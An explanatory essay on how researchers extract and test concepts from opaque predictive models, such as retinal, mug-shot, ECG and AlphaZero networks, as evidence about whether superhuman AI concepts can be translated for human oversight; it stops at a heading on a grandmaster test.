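# Unexplained scientific predictors as evidence about translating superhuman AI concepts

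## What an unexplained predictor is and why alignment researchers ask about it

In 2017 a team at Google trained a computer model to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the model ranks the two correctly about 97% of the time (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*). Ophthalmologists guess no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The result was surprising because doctors had been examining retinas since the mid-1800s and had never noticed that they contained information about a patient's sex.

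An *opaque predictor* is a model that predicts well from features its makers cannot state. Researchers have built such models in medicine, biology, physics and the social sciences, and in some cases they have worked out what a model was responding to and put it in a form other people could check. *Translation* means turning a model's feature into a statement or a skill that people can use and test. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, follow these attempts because future AI systems may come to rely on concepts that people lack. People might then be unable to tell what goals such a system pursues, or to specify its goals in their own terms.

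### How a neural network learns features

The Google model is a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies and adds these numbers, applies a simple nonlinear step, and produces a new list. Each later layer does the same to the list before it, and the last one produces a score for "male". The network is called "deep" because it has many layers. The multipliers are called parameters, or weights, and this network had 22 million of them.

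The network's parameters start at random values, and a training program then adjusts them automatically using photographs of patients whose sex is on record. For each photograph, the program compares the network's score with the right answer and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Poplin and colleagues trained their network on about 1.8 million photographs of 284,335 patients. They stopped when performance on a small reserved set of images no longer improved, since a network with that many parameters can otherwise start to memorise its training images.

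In older methods, a person chose the measurements. To predict heart disease from the retina, someone might measure the width of the blood vessels or how much they twist, then put those few numbers into a formula in which every term had a name. In deep learning, the network's layers compute the measurements themselves, and training keeps whatever reduces the error. A *feature* is a property of the input that affects the prediction. The word also refers to the direction in the network's internal activity that tracks this property, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers in some layer that rises and falls with it. Some features match things people have words for, but training doesn't require them to.

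### Measuring how well a model predicts

The 97-in-100 figure is an *AUC*, or "area under the curve". *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* defines it for medical tests as the probability that a model ranks a case and a non-case correctly. Suppose a model scores two men at 0.9 and 0.6, and five women at 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are ten ways to pair a man with a woman. The man at 0.9 outscores all five women and the man at 0.6 outscores three, so the model ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

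AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of patients a model classifies correctly at a fixed cut-off score. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a second network on the same task, which had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing where the test patients came from. Poplin and colleagues tested their network on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. None of these people were in the training data, but both organisations had supplied the training photographs. If some quirk in how an organisation takes or selects its photographs correlated with sex, a network that relied on the quirk would score better on a test using that organisation's photographs. An *external test*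 uses data from a place or source not used in training.

Korot and colleagues trained their network on photographs from UK Biobank and tested it on 252 from Moorfields Eye Hospital, where its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Moorfields is a referral hospital, and 43% of these photographs showed disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. Accuracy was 85.4% in eyes without this disease and 69.4% in eyes with it. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the diseased eyes, which counts against the network having merely learned a peculiarity of UK Biobank. But the test was small, and both cameras came from the same manufacturer.

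Drops of this kind are common in medical AI. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data. Almost a quarter of those studies reported a drop in performance of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only a minority of medical AI systems are tested on outside data at all.

### Why a good predictor does not come with an explanation

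Anyone who has a network's parameters can recompute any of its outputs exactly, but that does not explain how the network works. The retinal network's 22 million parameters describe it completely, but none of them is labeled as anything in a retina. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the study of neural networks' internals is odd because researchers know each part perfectly and still do not understand the whole. On this account, features resemble subatomic particles in that researchers have to posit them before looking for them.

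Researchers usually start with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. That narrows the search, but it doesn't show whether the network used the disc's colour, its shape or the vessels crossing it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, criticise heat maps in general for showing where a feature is without describing it. Poplin's team also had to train smaller, weaker networks to produce the maps, so they don't come from the network that scored 0.97. The features behind the prediction remain elusive even with heat maps and direct measurements, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

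An unexplained predictor may also contain no tidy explanation to find. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on planetary orbits, where the right explanation is well known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very precisely. Isaac Newton later explained them with his law of gravity, under which the pull between two bodies grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law yields Kepler's orbits and also applies to problems that Kepler's geometry cannot solve.

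Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict their positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on the planet at each point of its path. If the network had been using forces to compute orbits, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. The team next used a program to search for the formula that best fit these predictions. The formulas it found looked nothing like Newton's law and changed depending on which part of the data was used. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each good for one task.

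The problem persisted with more data, even in a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such networks' data are split). Its cause was still unclear when *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined it.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude from this case and from mixed results in biology that "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world". On this view, the problem is often what the network learned, which better tools for reading networks would not fix. That seems right for the orbits, but Posner and colleagues have reason to stress the failures because they are arguing for a rival design that builds in explanatory structure during training. The orbit test also checks only whether a network learned one known law, so a network could fail it and still respond to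 something real that nobody has described. The retinal network, for example, responds to something about retinas even if its computation is a patchwork.

Whenever people fail to translate a feature into words, they may lack the concept, or the feature may be a jumble with no short statement in any vocabulary. The two cases look much the same from the outside.

### Why this matters for alignment

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind (2025), starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Its example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert commentators, and Hewitt and colleagues hold that nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems pass human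 ability.

Superhuman performance alone does not show that a system uses concepts people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) separates three possible sources of such performance: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have. Only the last clearly requires concepts that people lack.

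Where such concepts do exist, they make goals hard to specify. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by choosing plans too complicated for its owner to follow. If no part of the AI's internal model corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "robber", the owner has no direct way to specify in the AI's terms that the diamond should stay in the vault, and locating human concepts inside an AI becomes a research problem of its own. The retinal network is already a small example of a future they describe, in which the best way to do biology is to train large networks on biological data, with "no guarantee that humans understood anything about these models" except that the predictions were good.

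How bad this gets depends on how many of a system's important concepts people could grasp with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as those that matter to a model's behaviour but that people cannot understand even with good explanations. They conjecture that there are few or none. The weak form of their conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and they consider the study of networks' internals unworkable if this weak form is false. They offer no argument for it and ask other researchers to prove or refute it.

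Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new thing at length. They partly agree, replying that a description may exist for any concept but that a long one is hard to use, as it would be if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". The dispute then becomes whether descriptions of machine concepts are short enough to think with, rather than whether people can describe those concepts at all.

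There is little evidence on how well superhuman AI concepts can be translated for people. Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and showed example positions to four top grandmasters. All four got better at finding the program's moves in positions of the same kind. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open safety problems, points out that even these players struggled when an idea clashed with accepted principles of play. It also calls for general procedures to translate between human and machine concepts.

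People have already attempted this kind of translation with opaque scientific predictors and checked the results. The checks are often good because researchers can test a proposed feature on new patients or in new experiments. In an example from outside medicine, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict from mugshots alone which defendants a judge would jail, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. They then had people work with the model until those people could describe some of what it was using, including things that neither experts nor earlier psychology research had identified.

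Alignment researchers ask how often attempts to explain such predictors succeed, what the successful attempts find, and how far the results apply to AI systems that outperform people in every domain. The comparison is imperfect because a retinal network performs one narrow task and pursues no goals.

### Four possible outcomes

A *concept*, for these purposes, is a feature that people can identify in new cases and reason with. Efforts to find out what a model's feature is can end in four ways:

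- Artifact: the feature predicts only because of how people collected or labelled the data.
- Recombination: people can state the feature briefly in concepts they already had, though nobody had combined them or tied them to this outcome.
- New concept: existing vocabulary cannot state the feature briefly, and people can nevertheless learn it and use it.
- Never translated: the model keeps predicting and nobody can say from what.

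These outcomes apply to single features, and one network may rely on many. Part of its accuracy could come from a quirk of the scanner and part from a blood-vessel pattern with an ordinary name, with the rest unaccounted for. The untranslated group is also provisional. It would include any alien concepts, patchworks that can't be stated briefly, and features that nobody has studied for long enough. Some of these may later turn out to be artifacts.

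## How a testable hypothesis is drawn out of an opaque model

To tell which of these four outcomes applies, researchers first have to extract the feature from the model in a form they can check. The steps are much the same for models of faces, heart tracings or text. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research lecture, describes four stages: a model scores every case, researchers compare high-scoring cases with low-scoring ones, someone names the difference, and researchers test the named difference on data they did not use to find it. Careful researchers also check beforehand that the model has found something beyond the known variables, and measure afterwards how much of the model's performance the named features reproduce.

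Ludwig and Mullainathan followed all of these steps in their study of judges' jailing decisions and published enough numbers to show how well each step worked.

### Showing that the model has found something

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within two days whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The law requires judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They had charges, past convictions, the judges' decisions, and the mug shots that the sheriff's office posts online. After dropping unusable records, they had 51,751 arrests from 2017 to early 2020. Judges jailed the defendant in about 23% of them.

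They trained their models on 22,696 of these cases and tested them on 9,604 others, keeping each person's arrests in the same group so that a model could not score well by recognising a face. They set aside another 19,009 cases and did not use them until a journal had accepted the paper, because researchers who try many models on the same test data will eventually find one that scores well by luck.

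One model used the written record (the charge, past convictions, age and sex), and the other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot. Together they had an AUC of 0.780. The mug-shot network alone had 0.625, far below the retinal network's 0.97, partly because judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything. But the quarter of defendants with the highest mug-shot scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, while the gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

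The network predicts how judges react to a defendant's face, not how the defendant will behave. Ludwig and Mullainathan considered whether the face might signal real risk. They calculated that the face's link to rearrest was only about half as strong as it would have to be to explain the judges' behaviour, and tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake. The calculation is rough because only released defendants could be rearrested.

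The network might still have rediscovered things that people already knew. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already tied to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. To catch anything people notice but can't list, they showed other workers pairs of defendants matched by sex, race and age, and paid a bonus for guessing which one the judge had jailed. The workers were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Ludwig and Mullainathan then put the ratings, the guesses and the network's score into a regression, which estimates each variable's contribution while holding the others fixed. The weight on the network's score fell only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the ratings and guesses didn't capture most of what the network had found.

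Dell and Rambachan say that known facial features leave about 78% of the signal unexplained. This matches a regression in the original study, in which all the known features and the workers' guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that some of the remaining variation may be prediction error rather than signal about judges, so 78% is an upper estimate of how much new signal the network had found.

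### Saliency maps and altered images

A saliency map, a common type of heat map, shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Like other heat maps, it locates a feature without describing it. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's example, the map for a cat detector highlights the whiskers but doesn't show whether longer, shorter or more even whiskers would make the animal look more like a cat. Maps also fail when a property is spread over the whole image, as age is in a picture of a face. When the researchers trained a network to predict age from mug shots, its saliency map highlighted nearly the entire face.

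A researcher can alter an image to raise the model's score, then compare it with the original to see where it changed and in which direction. Altering the image pixel by pixel doesn't work. Almost every possible combination of pixel values is not a face, so the picture soon stops looking like one. The score can also jump after changes too small for anyone to see.

Ludwig and Mullainathan got around this with a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real mug shots. The generator learns to produce pictures that the second network can't tell apart from real ones. After training, a small change to the list of numbers gives a slightly different but still realistic face. The researchers changed the list step by step in whatever direction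 raised the predicted chance of jail. In one example, two versions of the same synthetic man have predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

Two real mug shots differ in age, hair, lighting and much else, mostly in ways unrelated to the score. A morphed pair removes most of these unrelated differences. The researchers checked the method on age, where they knew the answer. They told people only that the two images in each pair differed in some hidden way, and gave feedback after each guess. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

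Morphing an image can't bring out a detail that the generator never learned to draw, however much the predictor relies on it. Morphing can also mislead by bringing out artifacts. If some police stations photographed people against a different background and also jailed more of them, morphing could change the background along with the face. That is useful to someone looking for artifacts, but anyone who assumes that the differences are all about the face will draw the wrong conclusion.

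The technique also works on signals other than pictures. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (2026), Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death from electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. According to Scientific American, they used more than 440,000 tracings from roughly 180,000 people in Sweden. The network picked out 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and these patients died of sudden cardiac death at a rate of 7.0% a year. Doctors' standard heart measurement had missed 86.1% of them. The predictor also held up on patients in the United States and Taiwan. The researchers then paired the network with a generative model of heart tracings, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had done with faces. They found an easily visible pattern that, as far as they know, nobody had described, although doctors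 have been reading these tracings for decades. According to Patient Care Online (2026), it is a slurring at the end of the R wave, the upward spike in each heartbeat, in one of the standard views of the heart.

### Real examples, probes and imitation models

Morphing needs a good generative model, and Dell and Rambachan know of no clear case of it working for text. Researchers can instead look at real cases with high and low scores. With large images, such as microscope slides of tumours, they often cut the image into small patches, score each one, group the highest-scoring patches by appearance, and ask a specialist what the patches in a group have in common. This method doesn't need a generative model because every patch is real tissue. However, high-scoring cases have many things in common besides the one that raised the score, so a specialist may name the wrong one.

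In a 2026 study summarised by Dell and Rambachan, Baron and colleagues trained a model on the written notes of child-protection investigators in Michigan to predict whether the investigators would open a case against a family. They then matched cases that had similar risk according to the official record, and compared high-scoring and low-scoring notes only within each matched group, so that differences between the notes couldn't come from facts already in the record.

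A *probe* is a small model, usually a weighted sum, trained to predict a property chosen in advance from the numbers inside a larger network. A probe might test whether a layer of the retinal network encodes the width of the blood vessels. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network's prediction may not depend on it. For example, a network can classify defendants as above or below the median age almost perfectly from their mug shots. Yet a ten-year difference in age changed the jailing network's score by only 0.6 percentage points, against 11.9 points for being male. Probes also can't find a feature nobody has thought of, because someone has to label examples of the property first. To find such features, researchers increasingly use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features without labels.

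An *imitation model* is a short formula or small decision tree that researchers train to copy the opaque model's output. It is attractive because people can read all of it, but even a close copy may reach the same answers in a different way. When two of its variables rise and fall together, their weights can also change a lot from one sample to the next while the predictions hardly change. The formulas fitted to the planetary-orbit network similarly changed with the part of the data used. The variables in an imitation model also usually have names already. The regression of the mug-shot network's scores on known facial features was an imitation model, and its poor fit was the evidence that something remained to be found.

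Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, look for cases that violate expected utility theory, the textbook account of how people choose between gambles. They trained a network on real choices between lotteries, then had a program search for lotteries where the network predicted that people would violate the theory. The search found both violations that economists already knew and new ones. In experiments with real money, people violated the theory on the new lotteries about as often as on the well-known ones. Such anomalies show where a theory fails, but researchers still have to work out why.

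### Putting the difference into words

Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited 54 people online rather than name the differences between the morphed faces themselves, because they worried that researchers would read their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with ink blots. They showed each person 50 pairs and asked which face had the higher predicted chance of jail. Participants earned a bonus for right answers and were told after each pair whether they had chosen correctly. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time.

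The researchers then asked participants to describe what they had seen. Three assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories and found that nearly 40% of participants had described how well-groomed the person was, typically with words like "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". People who had seen mostly different pairs named grooming at nearly the same rate, so the answer didn't depend on a few striking images.

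Grooming accounted for only part of the score, so the researchers had to hold it fixed to find the next feature. They built a new training set that paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and a matching skin tone. A network trained on this set could not use grooming to improve its predictions. They morphed faces using the new network and showed them to 52 people. This time about 22% of the comments described a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". In principle the cycle can continue until people stop agreeing on what they see, though matching gets harder with each added feature.

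Language models now often do the naming. In the child-protection study, a language model read the contrasting notes and named five themes, including evidence of injury and evidence that the home was adequate. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but it may not give the same answers, because people and language models tend to notice different things. Dell and Rambachan say that researchers have done little to compare the two systematically.

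### Testing the statement on fresh data

A named feature might be unrelated to the model's scores, which would mean people misread the clue. Or it might track the scores but not the real outcome, because it matches the part of the score that is error. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested for both problems. They had 343 new people rate 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and collected ratings for heavy-facedness on the test photographs in the same way. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, so the researchers averaged about eleven ratings for each test photograph.

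Both features correlated with the network's scores and with judges' decisions. The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. Defendants with heavy faces also went to jail less often, by 7 points. The results were similar in the 19,009 held-out cases.

When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for demographics, the four psychological traits and people's guesses, the effect of a heavy face on judges' decisions hardly changed, but the effect of grooming fell by half and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Ratings of competence, among other things, apparently capture much of the same impression as grooming. They also checked whether either feature was a proxy for drug problems, poor mental health, poverty or a baby face, and found that both still predicted judges' decisions.

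They also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Apart from race, none of them mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

All of this evidence is correlational. As a partial test of cause, the researchers randomly varied how groomed or how heavy synthetic faces looked, paired the faces with random criminal records, and asked ordinary people to act as judges. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Real judges might behave differently, and the researchers say only a field experiment could settle the question.

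Fresh data matter more when a program can propose thousands of candidate statements, because some will fit the original data by luck. Dell and Rambachan cite one project that generated 3,296 candidates, of which 13 survived a correction for the number tried. Even the survivors tend to look better than they are, because researchers pick the ones with the best test results, and those results are partly luck.

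### Recovered share and residual

The *recovered share* is the part of a model's above-chance performance that named features reproduce. Since an AUC of 0.5 is guessing, it is

recovered share = (AUC of named features − 0.5) / (AUC of model − 0.5).

Suppose a model predicts a disease with an AUC of 0.90, and doctors who score the same patients on two named features get 0.70. Chance is 0.50, so the named features recover 0.20 of the model's 0.40 improvement over chance, or 50%. The other 50% is the *residual*, which no named feature reproduces. Dell and Rambachan use the same formula, which they call "completeness", and allow measures other than AUC.

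Ludwig and Mullainathan do not report this number for the features they named, but their published AUCs allow the calculation:

| What ranks the defendants | AUC | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed and heavy-faced only | 0.553 | 42% |
| Demographics, skin tone and the four psychological traits | 0.586 | 69% |
| All of the above, plus people's guesses | 0.601 | 81% |
| The mug-shot network | 0.625 | 100% |

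These results look much better than the 78% of variation left unexplained. Known features alone recover more than two-thirds of the network's ability to rank defendants, but they account for only about a fifth of the variation in its scores. Adding the two new features raises that share only to 27%. The gap is partly due to error in the scores, which makes the 27% understate how much of the model the features explain. The 81% overstates it, because named features may predict the outcome without being what the model uses.

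The heavy-face ratings still predicted judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for the network's score, so the ratings carry some information that the score lacks. Adding all the named features to the network's score raised the AUC from 0.625 to 0.637, so the score did not contain all of their information. In an extreme case, the named features could have nothing to do with the model and still recover 100% of its performance. A high recovered share is therefore good evidence that people can predict the outcome without the model, but much weaker evidence that they know how the model works. To support the second claim, researchers should also report how well the named features reproduce the model's own scores.

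The formula also goes wrong when the two AUCs come from different data. Suppose the disease model's AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.80 at a second hospital, where the doctors scored their two features and got 0.70. The recovered share is 50% using the model's AUC from the first hospital and 67% using its AUC from the second. The mix of cases matters too, even within one study. The 15 legal staff judged 360 cases that the researchers had paired by sex and race. On those cases the network's AUC was only 0.576 and the two new features alone had 0.577, so the recovered share was about 100% instead of 42%. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but a higher share makes sense because the network gets much of its usual advantage from telling men from women, which grooming and heavy faces don't capture.

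The newer methods are reported to recover a large share of the signal in text. The five themes from the child-protection notes captured about 84% of the signal in notes that Baron and colleagues had held back. These notes are an easy case because investigators wrote them in ordinary words.

### What the naming step leaves out

A feature gets through this procedure only if somebody can put it into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that "whole new concepts that humans do not yet understand cannot be produced". Their participants learned to pick the right face two-thirds of the time, and that skill may have included things they couldn't describe, but the procedure kept only their descriptions. It is therefore well suited to finding new combinations of familiar concepts, such as the link between a heavy face and release from jail, but badly suited to finding new concepts. Published cases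 also over-represent features that are easy to name.

Dell and Rambachan measured how much predictive signal can be lost when a model's features are put into words. They took 2,951 survey answers in which people explained why prices were rising, and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that predicted how much inflation each person expected. These features recovered 77% of the predictive signal in 479 features that researchers had earlier coded by hand from the same answers. When a language model named each of the 20 features and Dell and Rambachan used the names instead, the share fell to 51%. Naming the features lost about a third of their signal, even though the data were plain English sentences about inflation.

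A residual of this kind is as provisional as the untranslated group of outcomes. Some of it may come from features that people can recognise but not describe, or from names too vague to measure well. Researchers can shrink it by repeating the cycle or writing better descriptions, and only what remains after repeated attempts is a serious candidate for something people can't grasp.

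## When a feature counts as a new concept

Once people have put a model's feature into words, they often call it new. That can mean four different things:

- A new word for an old property. "Heavy-faced" is a label of this kind, since people could always see that some faces are wider and rounder than others.
- A known property tied to a new outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan linked heavy faces to judges' decisions about jail, which earlier research had not done.
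- A new combination of known properties. A model trained on slides of colon tumours led pathologists to clusters of tumour cells lying next to fat, for example, and they already had words for both.
- A property that existing vocabulary cannot state briefly.

A feature can be a new concept only if existing words can't describe it briefly and people can learn to use it. Renaming a known property is not a discovery. Linking a known property to a new outcome is a recombination, as is combining known properties in a new way.

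### Why a short definition does not make a feature trivial

Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of about 23, and so does someone who weighs 90 kg and is 1.98 m tall. Neither weight nor height alone would put these two people in the same group.

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian statistician, noticed in the 1830s that adults' weight rises roughly with the square of their height. In 1972 the physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues compared the ratio of weight to height squared with other ways of combining the two numbers, and named it the body mass index. Doctors now treat an index of 25 as the start of overweight and 30 as the start of obesity. Researchers use the index to predict diabetes and to compare countries. They also argue about its faults, such as not distinguishing muscle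 from fat.

The index has a one-line definition, so it is a recombination of existing concepts. It still functions as a new concept, because people identify it in new cases, reason with it and make discoveries with it. The "natural slope" of a knot, which mathematicians defined with the help of a machine-learning model, also has a one-line definition and proved useful.

A recombination therefore differs from a new concept in how people teach it, not in how much it matters. Anyone with a scale and a tape measure can use body mass index, a recombination of height and weight, after reading one sentence. People have to teach a new concept through examples or practice, which takes longer and makes it harder to check that the learner has learned the right concept.

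### Five tests, and how each can mislead

Researchers can test whether a feature has a short definition in existing words and whether people can learn it. To check that the feature is real, they can also test whether it improves predictions beyond known concepts, appears in other datasets and models, and supports further predictions or interventions. Each of these five tests can give the wrong answer by itself.

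**Added predictive value.** Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether their mug-shot network improved predictions beyond a list of known concepts, and the result depended on what the list included. Grooming wasn't on it until people had looked at the morphed faces, so an everyday property counted as unexplained signal. A scanner quirk would also pass the test, since no medical concept accounts for it. Body mass index would fail if the comparison model already had height and weight and could calculate it from them.

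The same problem arises inside networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human ideas such as control of the centre in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded these ideas with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward alien representations. That may be right, but the drop in accuracy doesn't establish it, because the deeper layers could hold the same ideas in a form that the test couldn't read.

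Many features are useless even though their shortest definitions are long. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), an essay on what language models may represent that people have no concept for, supports this with a counting argument. A network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of sorting those states into two groups. With just 1,000 states there are 2^1000 sortings, but fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 binary digits. Almost every possible distinction therefore has a long definition, and almost none is useful. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting can't show which distinctions a trained network uses.

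The length of a definition also depends on the starting vocabulary. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Grue seems contrived to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define green. It makes sense to measure length using the vocabulary that specialists had before the model existed.

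A definition can also be short because it is loose. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these, but the feature might be more specific. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out more generally that people can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. So the length of a definition means little unless researchers also report how closely it reproduces the feature.

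If several networks trained separately on different data all learn a feature, it is probably not a quirk of one network. But familiar concepts such as age also recur, and so do artifacts when hospitals collect their data in the same way. Pierucci and colleagues add that two networks could learn the same distinction without anyone being able to put it into words. A real concept might also appear in only one model because no other model is good enough to learn it.

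**Learning from examples.** People can learn a feature from examples even if it isn't a new concept. They easily learned to pick the older of two morphed faces, though age is hardly a new concept, and they could learn to spot a scanner's quirk in the same way. Failing to learn a feature doesn't settle the question either, because failure depends on who is learning. Hewitt and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A chess idea that a champion could learn with help may be too hard for a club player.

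If a feature that predicts one outcome turns out to predict others, or to change them when people alter it, it is probably not a fluke. But old concepts pass this test too. High blood pressure predicts strokes, for example, and lowering it prevents some of them. Researchers can also intervene inside a network by raising or suppressing a feature and watching the output. This can show that the network uses the feature, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that a feature with a clear causal role may still turn out to have an ordinary name. Intervention also isn't always possible. Astronomers have many good concepts for stars, which they can't alter.

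### How researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests on one system. It is the journal version of the 2023 preprint on AlphaZero's chess concepts.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people lack.

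They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector, a list of weights for the numbers in one layer of the network. The weighted sum of those numbers is a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find such vectors without labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that its search had considered. If a concept motivated the choice, its score should be higher along the chosen line. So they looked for the smallest vector that meets this condition at every step:

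minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t from the start to T.

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) is the layer's list of numbers after t steps of the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the same for the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's weights. Minimising this sum pushes most weights to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require a positive gap between the two sides of the inequality. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

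The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The researchers also added worse lines that branched off at later moves, so that one vector would be less likely to mix several ideas.

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that separate the two versions should be ones AlphaZero learned late in training. To decide which layers to search, they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions each set covered. The grandmasters' games covered slightly more directions on the raw input (730 against 728), but AlphaZero's games covered more in layer 19 (8,269 against 7,857) and layer 23 (6,771 against 6,544), so they searched those two layers.

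### The teachability and novelty filters

Most of the vectors they found were of no use, so they kept only those that another network could learn from. For each vector, they collected positions, called prototypes, where the inequalities held. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

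The early version learned faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played positions of that kind as well as a version trained by ordinary self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

The novelty filter checked whether a concept fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from directions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions in grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

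An idea passes this filter if it fits positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games. An unusual mixture of familiar ideas could do that, so passing doesn't mean that people lack words for the idea. Schut and colleagues avoided verbal descriptions because any description in existing words will make a concept look like the ones people already have.

### The test with four grandmasters

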